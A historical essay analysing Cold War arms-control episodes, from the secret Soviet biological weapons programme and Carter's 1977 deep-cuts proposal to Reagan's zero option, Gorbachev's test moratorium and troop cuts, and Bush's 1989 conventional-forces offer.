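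The Soviet programme became by far the largest and most sophisticated of its kind, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, which summarises a 2012 book by Zilinskas and Milton Leitenberg. Its scientists tried to alter germs so that ordinary tests would not detect them. In one project, they tried to combine a bacterium with a virus so that treating a patient with an antibiotic against the bacterium would release the virus. But the Soviet Union never completed a system for delivering germs by its SS-18 intercontinental missile.

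### How the programme came to light

American intelligence on the programme was poor throughout the 1970s. An anthrax epidemic in Sverdlovsk in 1979 raised suspicion abroad, but Soviet officials blamed it on contaminated meat. Firm evidence came from Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist who defected to Britain in 1989.

In May 1990 the American and British ambassadors told the Soviet foreign ministry that they knew of a large secret biological weapons programme. The next day Lev Zaikov, the Politburo member responsible for military industry, sent Gorbachev a letter about the programme, which the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, has published. It is unclear how much Gorbachev had known before then. The History News Network's *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* reports that the government continued to conceal the programme.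 In 1992 Russian president Boris Yeltsin publicly admitted that the programme had violated the convention. Under Vladimir Putin, Russian officials went back to denying that an offensive programme had existed.

### Whether Moscow believed Nixon

People in Moscow seem to have differed over whether the United States had really given up biological weapons. All the former weapons scientists whom Zilinskas and Leitenberg interviewed had been told at KGB briefings that the United States was still developing them. Some found this crude propaganda, but others may well have believed it. Sergei Rogov, a leading Russian scholar of American policy, told interviewers that the Soviet military would not have trusted American assurances no matter what Washington did to prove them.

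Zilinskas thinks that senior intelligence officials had access to the raw reports, so they must have known that the American programme had ended. They may not have passed this on. Soviet military intelligence often exaggerated American capabilities, which helped generals get money for new weapons. Smirnov probably argued that the Americans had moved their work into companies and universities, a claim that was very hard to disprove. He could point to a 1970 article in an American Army journal about weapons that might affect only certain ethnic groups. In the Soviet Union such an article would usually have signalled official approval, and Soviet officers may have assumed the same of the United States.

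The United States also gave Moscow false evidence of a hidden American biological programme. Garthoff (2000), in *Polyakov's Run*, described how Dmitri Polyakov, a Soviet military intelligence general secretly working for the United States, passed it on. Zilinskas and Leitenberg call the deception "a horrendous mistake" and think it may have strengthened an existing Soviet belief that Nixon's renunciation was a fraud.

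It is hard to say how much the deception mattered. The Soviet leadership stepped up its biological work in January 1973, around the time false reports were arriving, but it had ordered the new programme in 1971. Zilinskas and Leitenberg date the start of the deception to the late 1960s, so earlier reports could have influenced the original decision. Even without the deception, Ovchinnikov's interest in research money and the military's habit of copying American technology would have favoured the programme. The two historians say they cannot definitively establish why the Soviet Union wanted the weapons.

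### What the renunciation cost

The renunciation probably did little direct military harm to the United States. Nixon gave up weapons that his advisers did not expect to need, while keeping nuclear and chemical weapons for retaliation and continuing research on defences against disease. The Soviet programme was a serious danger, but an American stock of anthrax would not have protected anyone from it, and the earlier American programme had not persuaded the Soviet Union to abandon its own.

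The one identifiable loss came from careless publication. In the 1970s the US government declassified many documents from the old programme, and Soviet designers appear to have used them. One of their small biological bombs closely resembled an American model described in the released papers. A president could have prevented this while still destroying the weapons.

Nixon may also have missed a chance to secure inspections by making them a condition of destroying the arsenal, though this is more speculative. But Khrushchev had refused even a few inspectors in 1963, and Brezhnev's government had more to hide. Insisting on inspections would more likely have prevented the treaty than made it verifiable. Without the treaty, both countries could have gone on developing biological weapons legally.

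The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention but secretly kept developing biological weapons until its collapse. The United States would have faced that deception even if it had kept its own arsenal until it signed the treaty. The convention gave the American and British governments legal grounds to protest in 1990, but they needed a defector to supply the evidence.

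## Carter's 1977 deep cuts and Reagan's 1981 zero option

In March 1977 President Carter called publicly for deep cuts in American and Soviet strategic nuclear weapons, and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, rejected his terms thirteen days later. In November 1981 President Reagan offered to cancel a planned deployment of American missiles in Europe if the Soviet Union scrapped the missiles it had aimed at the region. Brezhnev refused that as well, but in 1987 Mikhail Gorbachev signed a treaty that went further than Reagan's offer. Both presidents wanted the Soviet Union to give up weapons it already had, largely in exchange for the United States giving up weapons that were still being designed or not yet in place.

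### Carter and the Vladivostok limits

President Ford and Brezhnev had agreed on the outline of a treaty, SALT II, at Vladivostok in November 1974. Each side could keep up to 2,400 missile launchers and heavy bombers, of which up to 1,320 could carry multiple warheads that separate and strike different targets. Disputes over two weapons then held up the treaty. The Americans suspected that a new Soviet bomber, the Backfire, could reach the United States. The Soviets wanted strict limits on American cruise missiles, which fly low like small pilotless aircraft. They thought the Vladivostok text already covered cruise missiles launched from aircraft, but Henry Kissinger, Ford's secretary of state, maintained that it referred only to ballistic missiles.

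Carter thought the Vladivostok ceilings were too high. *Jimmy Carter and SALT II* (Oyos, 1996) says he believed the Soviets would readily accept a large cut if the United States made a serious offer. He had several warnings that they would not. Brezhnev sent him a harsh letter on 25 February, objecting mainly to cuts much deeper than those discussed at Vladivostok, according to Carter's memoirs, quoted in the Office of the Historian's *January–May 1977*. Brezhnev also attacked him for writing to the dissident Andrei Sakharov. Malcolm Toon, the incoming ambassador in Moscow, recalled in *The Foreign Service Journal* (2011) that he told Secretary of State Cyrus Vance, "This bird won't fly."

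On 17 March 1977, in *Address by President Carter Before the United Nations General Assembly*, Carter said he would prefer a deep reduction in strategic arms, with strict controls or even a freeze on new types of weapon. He added that a limited agreement on the settled parts of the Vladivostok accord might be much easier, but he gave no figures for either option.

Four days later, Vance privately gave provisional figures to the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin. Dobrynin (1977), in *Memorandum of Conversation, Ambassador Dobrynin with Secretary of State Cyrus Vance*, recorded that he asked what the Soviet Union would get in exchange. He told Vance that neither the limited version nor the ambitious one gave a real basis for agreement, and that the ambitious one looked even worse. Vance took both versions to Moscow a week later.

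### What the deep cuts would have cost each side

Vance handed over the texts on 28 March, and they are reproduced in the Soviet transcript, *Talks Between A.A.Gromyko and Cyrus Vance* (Wilson Center Digital Archive, 1977). The table compares the main limits in the ambitious proposal with those in the Vladivostok outline and the treaty that Carter and Brezhnev eventually signed.

| Limit for each side | Vladivostok, 1974 | Carter's proposal, March 1977 | SALT II, June 1979 |
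|---|---|---|---|
| Missile launchers and heavy bombers | 2,400 | 1,800 to 2,000 | 2,400, falling to 2,250 |
| Those with multiple warheads | 1,320 | 1,100 to 1,200 | 1,320 |
| Land-based missiles with multiple warheads | no separate limit | 550 | 820 |
| Heavy missiles, which only the Soviets had in modern form | no cut | 150 | no cut from 308 |

Carter also wanted to ban new and mobile intercontinental missiles, limit flight tests of existing ones to six a year, and ban cruise missiles with a range over 2,500 kilometres. The Backfire bomber would not count towards the total unless the Soviet Union deployed it as a strategic weapon.

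The cuts would have fallen mainly on the Soviet Union. The United States had about 2,150 launchers and bombers, so a ceiling of 2,000 would have required it to give up about 150. Vance conceded to Dobrynin that the Soviet reduction would be larger. The limit of 550 land-based missiles with multiple warheads matched the number the United States already had, while the Soviet Union would have had to halve its force of heavy missiles. Land-based missiles also mattered more to Soviet planners. *Negotiating Primacy*, an article in the *Texas National Security Review*, gives American estimates from 1980 that the Soviet Union kept 75 percent of its strategic warheads on land-based missiles, against 24 percent for the United States.

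Vance's answer was that the United States would give up the MX, a large and very accurate mobile missile still in development, which he argued was sufficient compensation for the heavy missiles. He also said that the limit on multiple warheads would affect the Americans more, because they were further ahead in fitting them. The MX might have become a serious threat to Soviet missile silos, so it had real value in the negotiations. But Brezhnev would have had to destroy missiles he had already deployed to stop one that Congress might never fund.

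The limited proposal kept the Vladivostok ceilings and left cruise missiles and the Backfire for later talks. It would have let the United States go on developing cruise missiles, the weapon the Soviets most wanted to restrict. Gromyko, still foreign minister, told Vance that a weapon becomes much harder to limit once a country has deployed it. He also dismissed the American concession on the Backfire as an offer "to give us what already belongs to us."

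### Rejection, and a return to private talks

Gromyko also objected to reopening the Vladivostok understanding. He asked Vance whether the next American government would throw out whatever this one agreed to. On 30 March he rejected both proposals, and Brezhnev did the same in person that evening. Vance had expected objections to particular numbers, perhaps with a counterproposal that could start serious bargaining. He wrote in his memoirs that the Soviets gave no hint of one and that the vehemence of their refusal angered him.

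Carter described both proposals to reporters the same afternoon. In *SALT Negotiations With the Soviet Union*, Carter (1977) admitted that he had received no advance indication that Brezhnev would accept. He also claimed that deep cuts would affect both sides "about the same", which was not what Vance had told Dobrynin nine days earlier.

Oyos blames the refusal partly on publicity, because Soviet leaders were used to receiving American proposals in confidence and thought Carter was after propaganda. Carter defended himself a few days later in Carter and Vance (1977), *Secretary of State Vance's Meetings With Soviet Leaders*, saying that Dobrynin had known the principles of both proposals before the talks, so they had not come as a shock. The Soviet records support him. Brezhnev had objected to deeper cuts in a private letter three weeks before the UN speech, and Dobrynin had turned down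 the actual numbers in a private meeting, so secrecy would probably not have saved the proposal.

Publicity may have done more harm afterwards, by making it harder for Carter to retreat. He confirmed to reporters that he intended to "hang tough" and said he did not want to make further proposals piecemeal. He also said he might have to commit himself more deeply to new weapons if the next round showed that the Soviets were not acting in good faith. Because Carter had offered only treaty terms and no unilateral restraint, the Soviet refusal left both arsenals as they were.

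The two governments then went back to quiet diplomacy. In April, Dobrynin made an unannounced visit to Vance at the State Department, arriving and leaving by car through the parking garage, as NZPA-Reuter's *Quiet start to new arms-cuts talks* reported. By October, after Carter had met Gromyko in Washington, the two sides were discussing a cut of perhaps 10 percent from the Vladivostok ceiling, according to Papers Past's *Unscheduled summit talks 'save S.A.L.T.'*. Carter and Brezhnev signed SALT II in Vienna in June 1979, along with a temporary protocol on cruise and mobile missiles. The Soviet side gave separate assurances about the Backfire.

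The result was close to what Ford had left behind. Time's *Vance and Gromyko work on the last details of an arms pact* pointed out that the Pentagon could add weapons under the emerging limits, while the Soviet Union would have to remove about 300, some of them ageing. At the signing, Carter asked Brezhnev for further cuts of 5 percent a year, and Brezhnev refused. Carter asked the Senate to suspend consideration of the treaty after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, and the Senate never approved it. Both sides still largely kept to the limits for several years.

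Dobrynin later wrote that Carter gave up "the bird in his hand" to chase a better one. That is a little unfair, because Ford had not finished the treaty either, and the disputes over cruise missiles and the Backfire took another two years to settle. Carter also had to think about the Senate. In WGBH's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Jimmy Carter* (1987), he said that the Joint Chiefs and his senior advisers fully supported all his proposals, but that he could never completely satisfy Henry Jackson, a hawkish Democratic senator. A proposal that cut mainly Soviet missiles was easier to agree on in Washington but harder to sell in Moscow.

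### The SS-20 and NATO's two-part decision

SALT II did not cover missiles that could reach Western Europe but not the United States. In the mid-1970s the Soviet Union began deploying a new missile of this kind, the SS-20. It carried three warheads, while the older SS-4 and SS-5 carried one each. It was also mobile, which made it hard to find and destroy. Helmut Schmidt, the West German chancellor, worried that a treaty balancing only the superpowers' long-range weapons would leave Europe exposed.

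In December 1979 NATO decided to base 572 American missiles in Western Europe from late 1983, and to offer talks on limiting such missiles in the meantime. The plan called for 108 Pershing II ballistic missiles, which could reach the western Soviet Union within minutes, and 464 slower ground-launched cruise missiles. The date gave the negotiators a deadline, but it also gave the Soviet government a reason to wait, since public opposition in Europe might stop the deployment without any Soviet concession. Hundreds of thousands of people demonstrated against the missiles in Bonn in October 1981.

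### Whether Reagan's advisers wanted a yes

Reagan's administration disagreed about what to propose. Defence Secretary Caspar Weinberger and his assistant secretary, Richard Perle, wanted to demand that the Soviets remove all their missiles in exchange for the Americans cancelling all of theirs. The idea had already circulated among West German Social Democrats. Secretary of State Alexander Haig and his department preferred to seek equal numbers at the lowest possible level, with zero as the ideal. Haig thought it absurd to expect the Soviets to dismantle a force they had already built in return for an American promise not to build one. He later wrote that the plan's fatal flaw was that it was not negotiable.

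Weinberger also expected the Soviets to reject the plan. He told the National Security Council in October 1981 that they certainly would, and argued that they would be on the defensive either way. Perle always maintained that the terms were serious, because any partial limit would leave the Soviet Union with mobile missiles that it could move back towards Europe. Both men could have sincerely wanted zero and still seen a refusal as useful, since it would help European governments justify the deployment.

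Reagan took the Pentagon's side. He announced the offer at the National Press Club in Washington on 18 November, twelve days before talks were due to open in Geneva, in a speech that NZPA-Reuter's *U.S. to propose big N-arms cut in Europe* called "hastily arranged". Reagan (1981) said in *Arms Reduction and Nuclear Weapons* that the United States would cancel its deployment if the Soviets dismantled their SS-20s, SS-4s and SS-5s. The offer, which people called the zero option, did not include British and French missiles.

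Reagan clearly meant to reach an audience beyond the Kremlin. In *Diary Entry*, Reagan (1981) called his address "the speech to the world" and wrote that it had been wonderfully received everywhere except in Russia, where TASS was "screaming bloody murder". Some members of Congress used the offer in domestic debate. Jack Edwards, a Republican representative, said that the B-1 bomber was one of the bargaining chips the president should have when he negotiated, according to Press' *Reagan missile offer 'made in good faith'* (1981), a New Zealand newspaper report.

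Reagan's 1981 speech gave Soviet leaders no evidence that he was sincere. He gave up nothing by making the offer, and he would have made the same one if he had only wanted to win over European voters. The missiles he conditionally offered to cancel were still two years from deployment, and there was some chance that protesters would stop them without any Soviet concessions.

### The walk in the woods and the walkout

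The American negotiator, Paul Nitze, thought the zero option would not produce an agreement. On 16 July 1982, during a walk in the Jura mountains near Geneva, he and his Soviet counterpart, Yuli Kvitsinsky, worked out a compromise on their own initiative. Each side would have 75 launchers in Europe. Each Soviet launcher would carry one SS-20 with three warheads, and each American launcher would carry four single-warhead cruise missiles, giving the Soviet Union 225 warheads and the United States 300. In return, the United States would give up the Pershing II. The Soviet Union would also freeze its SS-20s in Asia at 90.

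Both governments rejected the package. In Washington, Weinberger and Perle objected to trading away the only fast American missile while the Soviets kept theirs, and Reagan agreed with them. Kvitsinsky came back to Geneva in September with a refusal from Moscow. The Americans missed a chance to test Soviet interest, but a treaty was doubtful because the Soviet government still refused to accept any new American missiles in Europe.

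Yuri Andropov, who succeeded Brezhnev in November 1982, soon publicly offered to reduce the SS-20s in Europe to 162, the number of British and French missiles, if the United States deployed nothing. NATO refused because this would have left the Soviet Union the only superpower with such missiles in Europe. In March 1983 Reagan, under pressure from his allies, proposed an interim agreement at equal levels above zero. In the Reagan Library's *Remarks in an Interview With Six Journalists* (1983), he insisted that he had promised from the start to negotiate in good faith on any legitimate proposal.

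Equal levels would still have allowed some American missiles, and the talks made no further progress. The West German parliament approved the deployment on 22 November 1983. The Soviet delegation walked out of the talks the next day, as the first Pershing IIs arrived.

### How Gorbachev came to accept zero

Soviet and American negotiators returned to Geneva in March 1985, just as Gorbachev took office. The new talks covered medium-range missiles, strategic weapons and space weapons, and the Soviet Union wanted to settle all three together. Its main target was the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), Reagan's missile defence programme. In January 1986, as part of his plan to abolish all nuclear weapons, Gorbachev proposed removing Soviet and American medium-range missiles from Europe. He soon stopped insisting on compensation for British and French forces.

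At a summit in Reykjavik in October 1986, Gorbachev and Reagan agreed in principle to remove all intermediate-range missiles from Europe and limit each side to 100 warheads elsewhere. But Gorbachev would not sign anything unless Reagan confined research on the Strategic Defense Initiative to the laboratory, and Reagan refused. This dispute was harder to resolve than the missile numbers because neither man thought he could give way.

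On 28 February 1987 Gorbachev publicly stopped linking an agreement on medium-range missiles to SDI. Alexander Yakovlev, a close adviser, had urged him to do this, and Sakharov, whom Gorbachev had recently allowed home from internal exile, had made the same case at a public forum in Moscow. The linkage had not stopped SDI and was only preventing an agreement on missiles that Gorbachev had his own reasons to remove.

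Gorbachev then went further than the Americans had asked in 1981. In April 1987 he offered to eliminate missiles with ranges between 500 and 1,000 kilometres, of which the Soviet Union had far more. In July he gave up the 100 warheads he had wanted to keep in Asia. He also included the SS-23, although the Soviet military said its range was only 400 kilometres, and this angered many of his officers. In August the West German chancellor, Helmut Kohl, removed one of the last obstacles by promising to scrap his forces' 72 older Pershing missiles.

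Reagan and Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in Washington on 8 December 1987. It banned both countries' ground-launched ballistic and cruise missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, whether nuclear or conventional. By June 1991 the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles, including 654 SS-20s, and the United States had destroyed 846. Inspectors from each side visited the other's bases and watched the gates of a missile plant. Khrushchev, by contrast, had withdrawn an offer of two or three inspections a year during the 1963 test ban talks. The treaty lasted until the United States withdrew in 2019, accusing Russia of violating it.

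*The Purposes of Arms Control*, also in the *Texas National Security Review*, notes that the zero option covered only the land-based missiles of two countries, a narrower scope than talk of eliminating a whole class of weapons suggests. The United States could still put cruise missiles on ships and aircraft, where it was strong.

### Why the answer changed

Supporters of the deployment say that it made the Soviets bargain. They have a good case, because in 1981 Brezhnev could get only a promise not to deploy missiles, whereas by 1987 the United States had more than 400 in Western Europe that Gorbachev could get removed. Gorbachev compared the Pershing II to a pistol held to his country's head. Reagan's offer would probably have gone nowhere if he had not also pressed on with NATO's plan, although Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Reagan's Zero Option* (2013) credits him with finding "a better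 way" than simply doing that.

But the Soviets first responded to deployment by walking out of the talks. Neither Andropov nor his successor, Konstantin Chernenko, accepted zero after the missiles arrived. Gorbachev did so as part of a wider change in Soviet policy. He wanted to reduce the burden of military spending and thought the SS-20 had been a serious mistake. Deployment also can't explain why he agreed to destroy more than twice as many weapons as the Americans, or why he added shorter-range ones that nobody had mentioned in 1981. It gave a Soviet leader something to gain from zero, but it took one with different priorities to accept it.

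Reagan's public commitment also explains why the United States did not back out when Gorbachev agreed. By 1987 some prominent Americans had come to value the missiles regardless of what the Soviets had deployed, because they thought the missiles tied American nuclear forces to the defence of Europe. Richard Nixon and Kissinger warned in a joint article against giving them up, and General Bernard Rogers, NATO's military commander, made similar objections. Reagan could hardly make that argument after promising for six years to trade all the missiles away. European governments had also defended the deployment to their voters by pointing to the zero option.

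It is hard to know how much this constrained Reagan. He disliked nuclear weapons and probably wanted the treaty anyway. *Negotiating Primacy* argues that his administration kept seeking military advantage in the parallel talks on strategic arms, and the INF Treaty also fits that account, because the Soviets destroyed far more missiles than the Americans did. Either way, he had little reason to refuse. A November 1987 White House memo, *The Zero Option Proposal to the Soviets* (Skidmore 1987), traced the offer back to the Press Club speech, so his staff evidently wanted to establish that the idea was his.

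The Reagan administration also made a less famous demand, that inspectors be able to visit suspicious sites almost anywhere at short notice. When the Soviets moved towards accepting this in 1987, American intelligence agencies and defence contractors objected to having Soviet inspectors in their own buildings, and the administration reduced its demand.

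## Gorbachev's test moratorium and troop cuts, 1985 to 1988

Mikhail Gorbachev halted Soviet nuclear tests in August 1985 for almost 19 months. The United States never joined the moratorium and carried out more than 20 tests during it. In December 1988 Gorbachev announced large cuts in the Soviet army without asking for anything in return, and within six months President George H. W. Bush responded by proposing troop cuts on both sides. Western officials doubted Gorbachev's motives both times, but they found the troop cuts harder to dismiss because the cuts would make a Soviet attack on Western Europe more difficult whatever his motives were.

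### The moratorium

The Soviet government first proposed a joint halt to nuclear tests in the spring of 1985. It suggested starting on 6 August, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima, but warned that it might cancel the halt if the Americans did not join, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Ready for Moratorium on Atomic Tests*. On 10 June Gorbachev wrote privately to President Reagan, proposing that both countries stop testing as soon as possible.

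On 28 July a Soviet diplomat in Washington delivered a second letter to inform Reagan that the Soviet Union would now stop nuclear testing on its own. Gorbachev announced this publicly the next day, before Reagan had replied. The Soviet mission to the United Nations circulated his statement in *Letter dated 30 July 1985 from the Acting Permanent Representative* (Safronchuk, 1985). The halt would last until 1 January 1986, and longer if the United States also refrained from testing. Gorbachev said he wanted "to set a good example" and did not mention inspections.

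Gorbachev kept renewing the moratorium even though the United States continued testing. He first renewed it in January 1986. In March he promised not to test until the next American explosion, as the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Won’t Test A-Arms if U.S. Doesn’t* reported. American tests that spring released him from the promise, but in May he renewed the moratorium anyway, in a speech about the Chernobyl reactor accident. In August he extended it to the end of the year and challenged Reagan to sign a test ban at their next summit. He renewed it once more in January 1987. The United States tested again in early February, and the Soviet Union resumed its own tests on 26 February.

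The long test moratorium seems to have caused Gorbachev some trouble at home. In August 1986 he acknowledged that letters from Soviet citizens expressed "justified" alarm. FBIS Trends (1986), an American government analysis of foreign media, concluded that he was trying to reassure the public and the armed forces that his arms control policies would not endanger the country.

### Why Washington refused

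Many officials in the Reagan administration distrusted any moratorium without verification. Jack Matlock, the Soviet specialist on the National Security Council staff, wrote in his memoirs that they remembered Khrushchev's sudden return to testing in 1961 and were determined "never to be taken in again".

They also thought Gorbachev had stopped testing at a convenient moment. Some believed the Soviet Union had carried out an unusually large number of tests just beforehand. Reagan told reporters in August 1985 that the Soviets had finished their tests and that a joint halt would keep the Americans from catching up. He said the United States would join a permanent ban once it had matched the Soviet Union militarily, according to NZPA-Reuter's *Reagan not ready yet*. A White House spokesman quickly said this was not a new initiative.

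If Reagan was right about the timing, the Soviet Union gave up very little in the first five months of the moratorium. His argument weakened with each renewal, since a country that had finished its tests for 1985 would normally have wanted more in 1986. But even in a long halt, the Soviet Union would probably have given up less than the United States. The United States was in the middle of a nuclear modernisation programme that Reagan had begun in 1981, including the MX missile and the B-1 bomber. Soviet modernisation had slowed, and the weapons historian Pavel Podvig counts only one new Soviet strategic missile programme in the 1980s. According to the political scientist Nicholas Wheeler, American officials therefore saw the moratorium as a cynical attempt to hold back their own plans.

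Reagan's missile defence programme, SDI, gave them another reason for suspicion. One of its proposed weapons, a laser powered by a nuclear explosion, could not be developed without nuclear tests. Bidgood and Revill found some support for the suspicion in a Soviet paper written for the 1986 Reykjavik summit, which described how limits on testing could restrain American work on directed energy and space weapons. The paper came a year after the moratorium began, so it doesn't prove that restraining this work was the original motive.

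The way Gorbachev announced the halt also counted against him. Matlock thought that telling the public and the other government at almost the same time was typical Soviet procedure "when no agreement is expected". Officials drafted a letter in which Reagan would tell Gorbachev that he had learned of the public announcement "with regret and some surprise". The surprise is doubtful, because a moratorium on the Hiroshima anniversary had been widely expected, according to a State Department memo in the Reagan Library's White House file *CHRON August 1985 (5)*.

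A quieter approach might have reduced the irritation, but it probably would not have changed Washington's answer. Gorbachev's private proposal in June had not produced a joint halt either. In December 1985 Reagan concluded that the United States would have to keep testing for as long as it relied on nuclear weapons for its security. A State Department spokesman said much the same in August 1986, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gorbachev Extends Nuclear Test Moratorium Till Jan. 1*. American officials doubted Gorbachev's sincerity, but on that view they would have refused even if they had believed him.

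### The invitation to Nevada

Reagan countered by inviting Soviet experts to the American test site in Nevada to measure the size of an explosion with their own equipment. The offer was meant to address a dispute over two earlier treaties, which the Senate had not approved and the administration said it could not adequately verify. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited underground weapons tests to 150 kilotons, and the Peaceful Nuclear Explosions Treaty of 1976 set similar limits on explosions for purposes such as digging canals.

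At the United Nations in September 1984, Reagan had already proposed exchanging visits, and by June 1985 officials were considering an invitation without conditions. In comments held in the Reagan Library's *Nuclear* file, the Joint Chiefs of Staff warned that if the Soviets accepted, the United States might have to forbid some Soviet equipment for intelligence reasons, which would let Moscow accuse it of making the offer in bad faith.

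Gorbachev's letter of 28 July made the invitation urgent. An internal American memo recommended issuing it at once "as a counter to the Soviet ploy", and a White House spokesman announced it shortly before Gorbachev announced the moratorium. Both governments were trying to reach the newspapers first, and each complained about the other's propaganda. The next day the State Department told its embassies to say that the invitation was not a response to the moratorium. This was fair about the origin of the idea but misleading about why Reagan had made the invitation public when he did.

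Some American officials wanted to move the argument out of public view. A draft letter to Gorbachev proposed that each leader name a representative for confidential talks on testing. Secretary of State George Shultz agreed to the text, and Matlock had it ready in case Robert McFarlane, the national security adviser, decided that Reagan should send it.

Shultz's draft letter to the Soviet foreign minister, in the Reagan Library's *CHRON August 1985 (4)*, suggested that American and Soviet experts visit each other's test sites to work out better ways of monitoring. If they succeeded, the administration would submit the two old treaties to the Senate and join in announcing talks on lowering the limit on tests.

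Gorbachev also became more open to verification. The Los Angeles Times (1985) reported that in November 1985 he urged the nuclear powers to agree to a test ban that might allow some form of international checking. The next summer his government let a private American group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, set up seismic instruments near the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan. The monitoring answered part of the American objection, but it did not make the administration more willing to stop testing.

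Official contacts grew slowly. American and Soviet experts met six times in Geneva between July 1986 and July 1987, and in September 1987 the two governments agreed to open full negotiations on testing by the end of the year. In January 1988 teams from each country visited the other's test sites. Later that year, in the Joint Verification Experiment, American scientists measured a Soviet explosion in Kazakhstan and Soviet scientists measured an American one in Nevada. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 and the Peaceful Nuclear Explosions Treaty of 1976 entered into force in December 1990, with new verification rules.

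This was much closer to Shultz's sequence than to Gorbachev's proposal, since both countries went on testing. Bidgood and Revill think the moratorium helped put testing limits back on the agenda, which seems plausible because the expert meetings began while it was in force. But the site visits came nearly a year after the moratorium ended, when relations had improved for other reasons, including the INF Treaty.

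### The plan to abolish nuclear weapons

Gorbachev renewed the moratorium in January 1986 as part of an offer to eliminate all nuclear weapons by 2000. He wrote to Reagan on 14 January and published the plan the next day, again without waiting for a reply.

The plan had three stages. In the first, lasting five to eight years, the United States and the Soviet Union would halve their strategic arsenals and remove their medium-range missiles from Europe. In the second, starting in 1990, Britain, France and China would freeze their own forces, and all the nuclear powers would scrap their short-range weapons and stop testing. In the third, between 1995 and the end of the century, they would eliminate their remaining nuclear weapons. The plan also required a ban on space weapons, which Reagan was certain to resist because it threatened SDI.

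The National Security Archive (2016) traces the proposal to the spring of 1985, when Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, chief of the Soviet General Staff, ordered a small group to draft it. The drafters thought the Americans would almost certainly refuse, and expected the proposal to strengthen the Soviet bargaining position and win propaganda points, much as some of Reagan's advisers had expected of the zero option in 1981. Akhromeyev also saw an advantage if the Americans agreed, because the Soviet Union would still have its superiority in conventional weapons.

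Gorbachev seems to have taken the plan more seriously. He thought its boldness might appeal to Reagan, who had often said he wanted a world without nuclear weapons. According to his spokesman and biographer Andrei Grachev, he also used it to trap his own military into supporting very deep cuts. Soviet generals had written the proposal, so they could hardly object to disarmament in principle.

Reagan's advisers disagreed about Gorbachev's proposal to abolish nuclear weapons. Weinberger considered it unhelpful propaganda and wanted to keep the American position unchanged. Kenneth Adelman, director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, told Reagan that Gorbachev was using Reagan's own vision "as bait to stop SDI". Perle opposed even holding a high-level meeting on the reply, because he feared Reagan would then order officials to prepare a plan for abolition. Shultz wanted to use the proposal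 to start serious negotiations. He reminded his department's arms control officials that the president, unlike them, thought abolition "a hell of a good idea".

Reagan was more interested in the plan than most of his advisers were. When Shultz and Nitze briefed him on the letter, he asked why they should wait until 2000. He wrote in his diary on 3 February that some officials wanted to label the plan a publicity stunt and that he had refused. He thought that working on the details would expose the plan if it was a stunt.

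At a meeting that day, Reagan's advisers compromised by agreeing to welcome the goal but negotiate only on the first steps. European and Asian allies gave them further reasons for caution. Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher strongly opposed any plan that would remove American nuclear protection from Europe, though the West German chancellor, Helmut Kohl, supported the goal. Reagan's reply of 22 February addressed only the part about medium-range missiles. Gorbachev took this as a dismissal, and in April he asked visiting members of Congress why nobody would "catch Gorbachev at his word".

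Sceptics in Washington doubted that the plan to abolish nuclear weapons was sincere. They were largely right about the officers who wrote it but probably wrong about Gorbachev, who approved it. American officials could not have known this from the text, because a sincere author and an insincere one would have used the same words. They did know that abolition would leave Western Europe facing larger Soviet conventional forces. They stated this directly in an options paper, and Akhromeyev had been counting on it.

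### The troop cuts of December 1988

Gorbachev began to address that objection in his speech to the United Nations on 7 December 1988. He promised to cut 500,000 men from the Soviet armed forces, including 50,000 from the troops in East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary. Those forces would also lose 5,000 tanks, and six of their tank divisions would withdraw by 1991 and disband. Cuts across Eastern Europe and the western Soviet Union would total 10,000 tanks, 8,500 artillery pieces and 800 combat aircraft.

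The location of the cuts mattered as much as their size. NATO planners worried that Soviet divisions already in East Germany could attack before Western governments had mobilised or American reinforcements had crossed the Atlantic. Gorbachev promised to withdraw tank divisions, which would have led such an attack, along with airborne assault units and the engineers who would have carried Soviet armour across West German rivers. Without these forces, Soviet commanders would have had to bring replacements from the Soviet Union before attacking, and American satellites would have had a good chance of seeing them move.

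Removing 10,000 tanks would still have left the Warsaw Pact with roughly two and a half times as many in Europe as NATO. A few weeks earlier, NATO had estimated that the Warsaw Pact had about 51,500 tanks there, compared with its own 16,400. A determined Soviet leader could also have sent the divisions back later, though re-forming a disbanded division takes much longer than resuming nuclear tests.

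NATO governments welcomed the speech but pointed to the remaining imbalance. Bush, who took office the following month, was cautious and ordered a long review of policy towards the Soviet Union. His national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft, suggested publicly in January 1989 that Gorbachev might be trying to divide the Western alliance. Western officials mostly accepted that Gorbachev would make the cuts but argued about what he hoped to gain from them.

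The troop cuts gave Western governments better evidence of Soviet intentions than the test moratorium had, because those governments could watch the tanks leave. The Soviet army invited Western journalists to see the first ones depart from Hungary in April 1989. The withdrawal also addressed the threat that worried NATO most, whereas the halt to Soviet tests had left every existing missile in place. The political scientist Andrew Kydd later used Gorbachev's concessions as an example of how costly signals can build trust.

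Gorbachev also asked less of the United States with the troop cuts than with the moratorium. He had invited the United States to join the moratorium and give up tests that its government wanted, so Reagan's officials had to defend a refusal, and casting doubt on Gorbachev's sincerity was an obvious way to do it. Bush could benefit from the troop cuts without agreeing to anything, so his officials had less reason to argue that the offer was a trick.

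### Bush's proposal and the 1990 treaty

New talks on conventional forces in Europe opened in Vienna in March 1989, replacing negotiations that had produced no agreement in fifteen years. By May, Bush was under pressure to do more than study the subject. Gorbachev was popular in Western Europe, and NATO was divided over whether to modernise its short-range nuclear missiles, most of which were in West Germany.

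Bush made his own public offer at a NATO summit in Brussels on 29 May. He proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union each keep no more than 275,000 ground and air force personnel on foreign territory in Europe. The Americans would have to withdraw about 30,000 and the Soviets about 325,000. He also agreed to include combat aircraft and helicopters in the talks, as the Soviet side had wanted, and called for an agreement within six months to a year.

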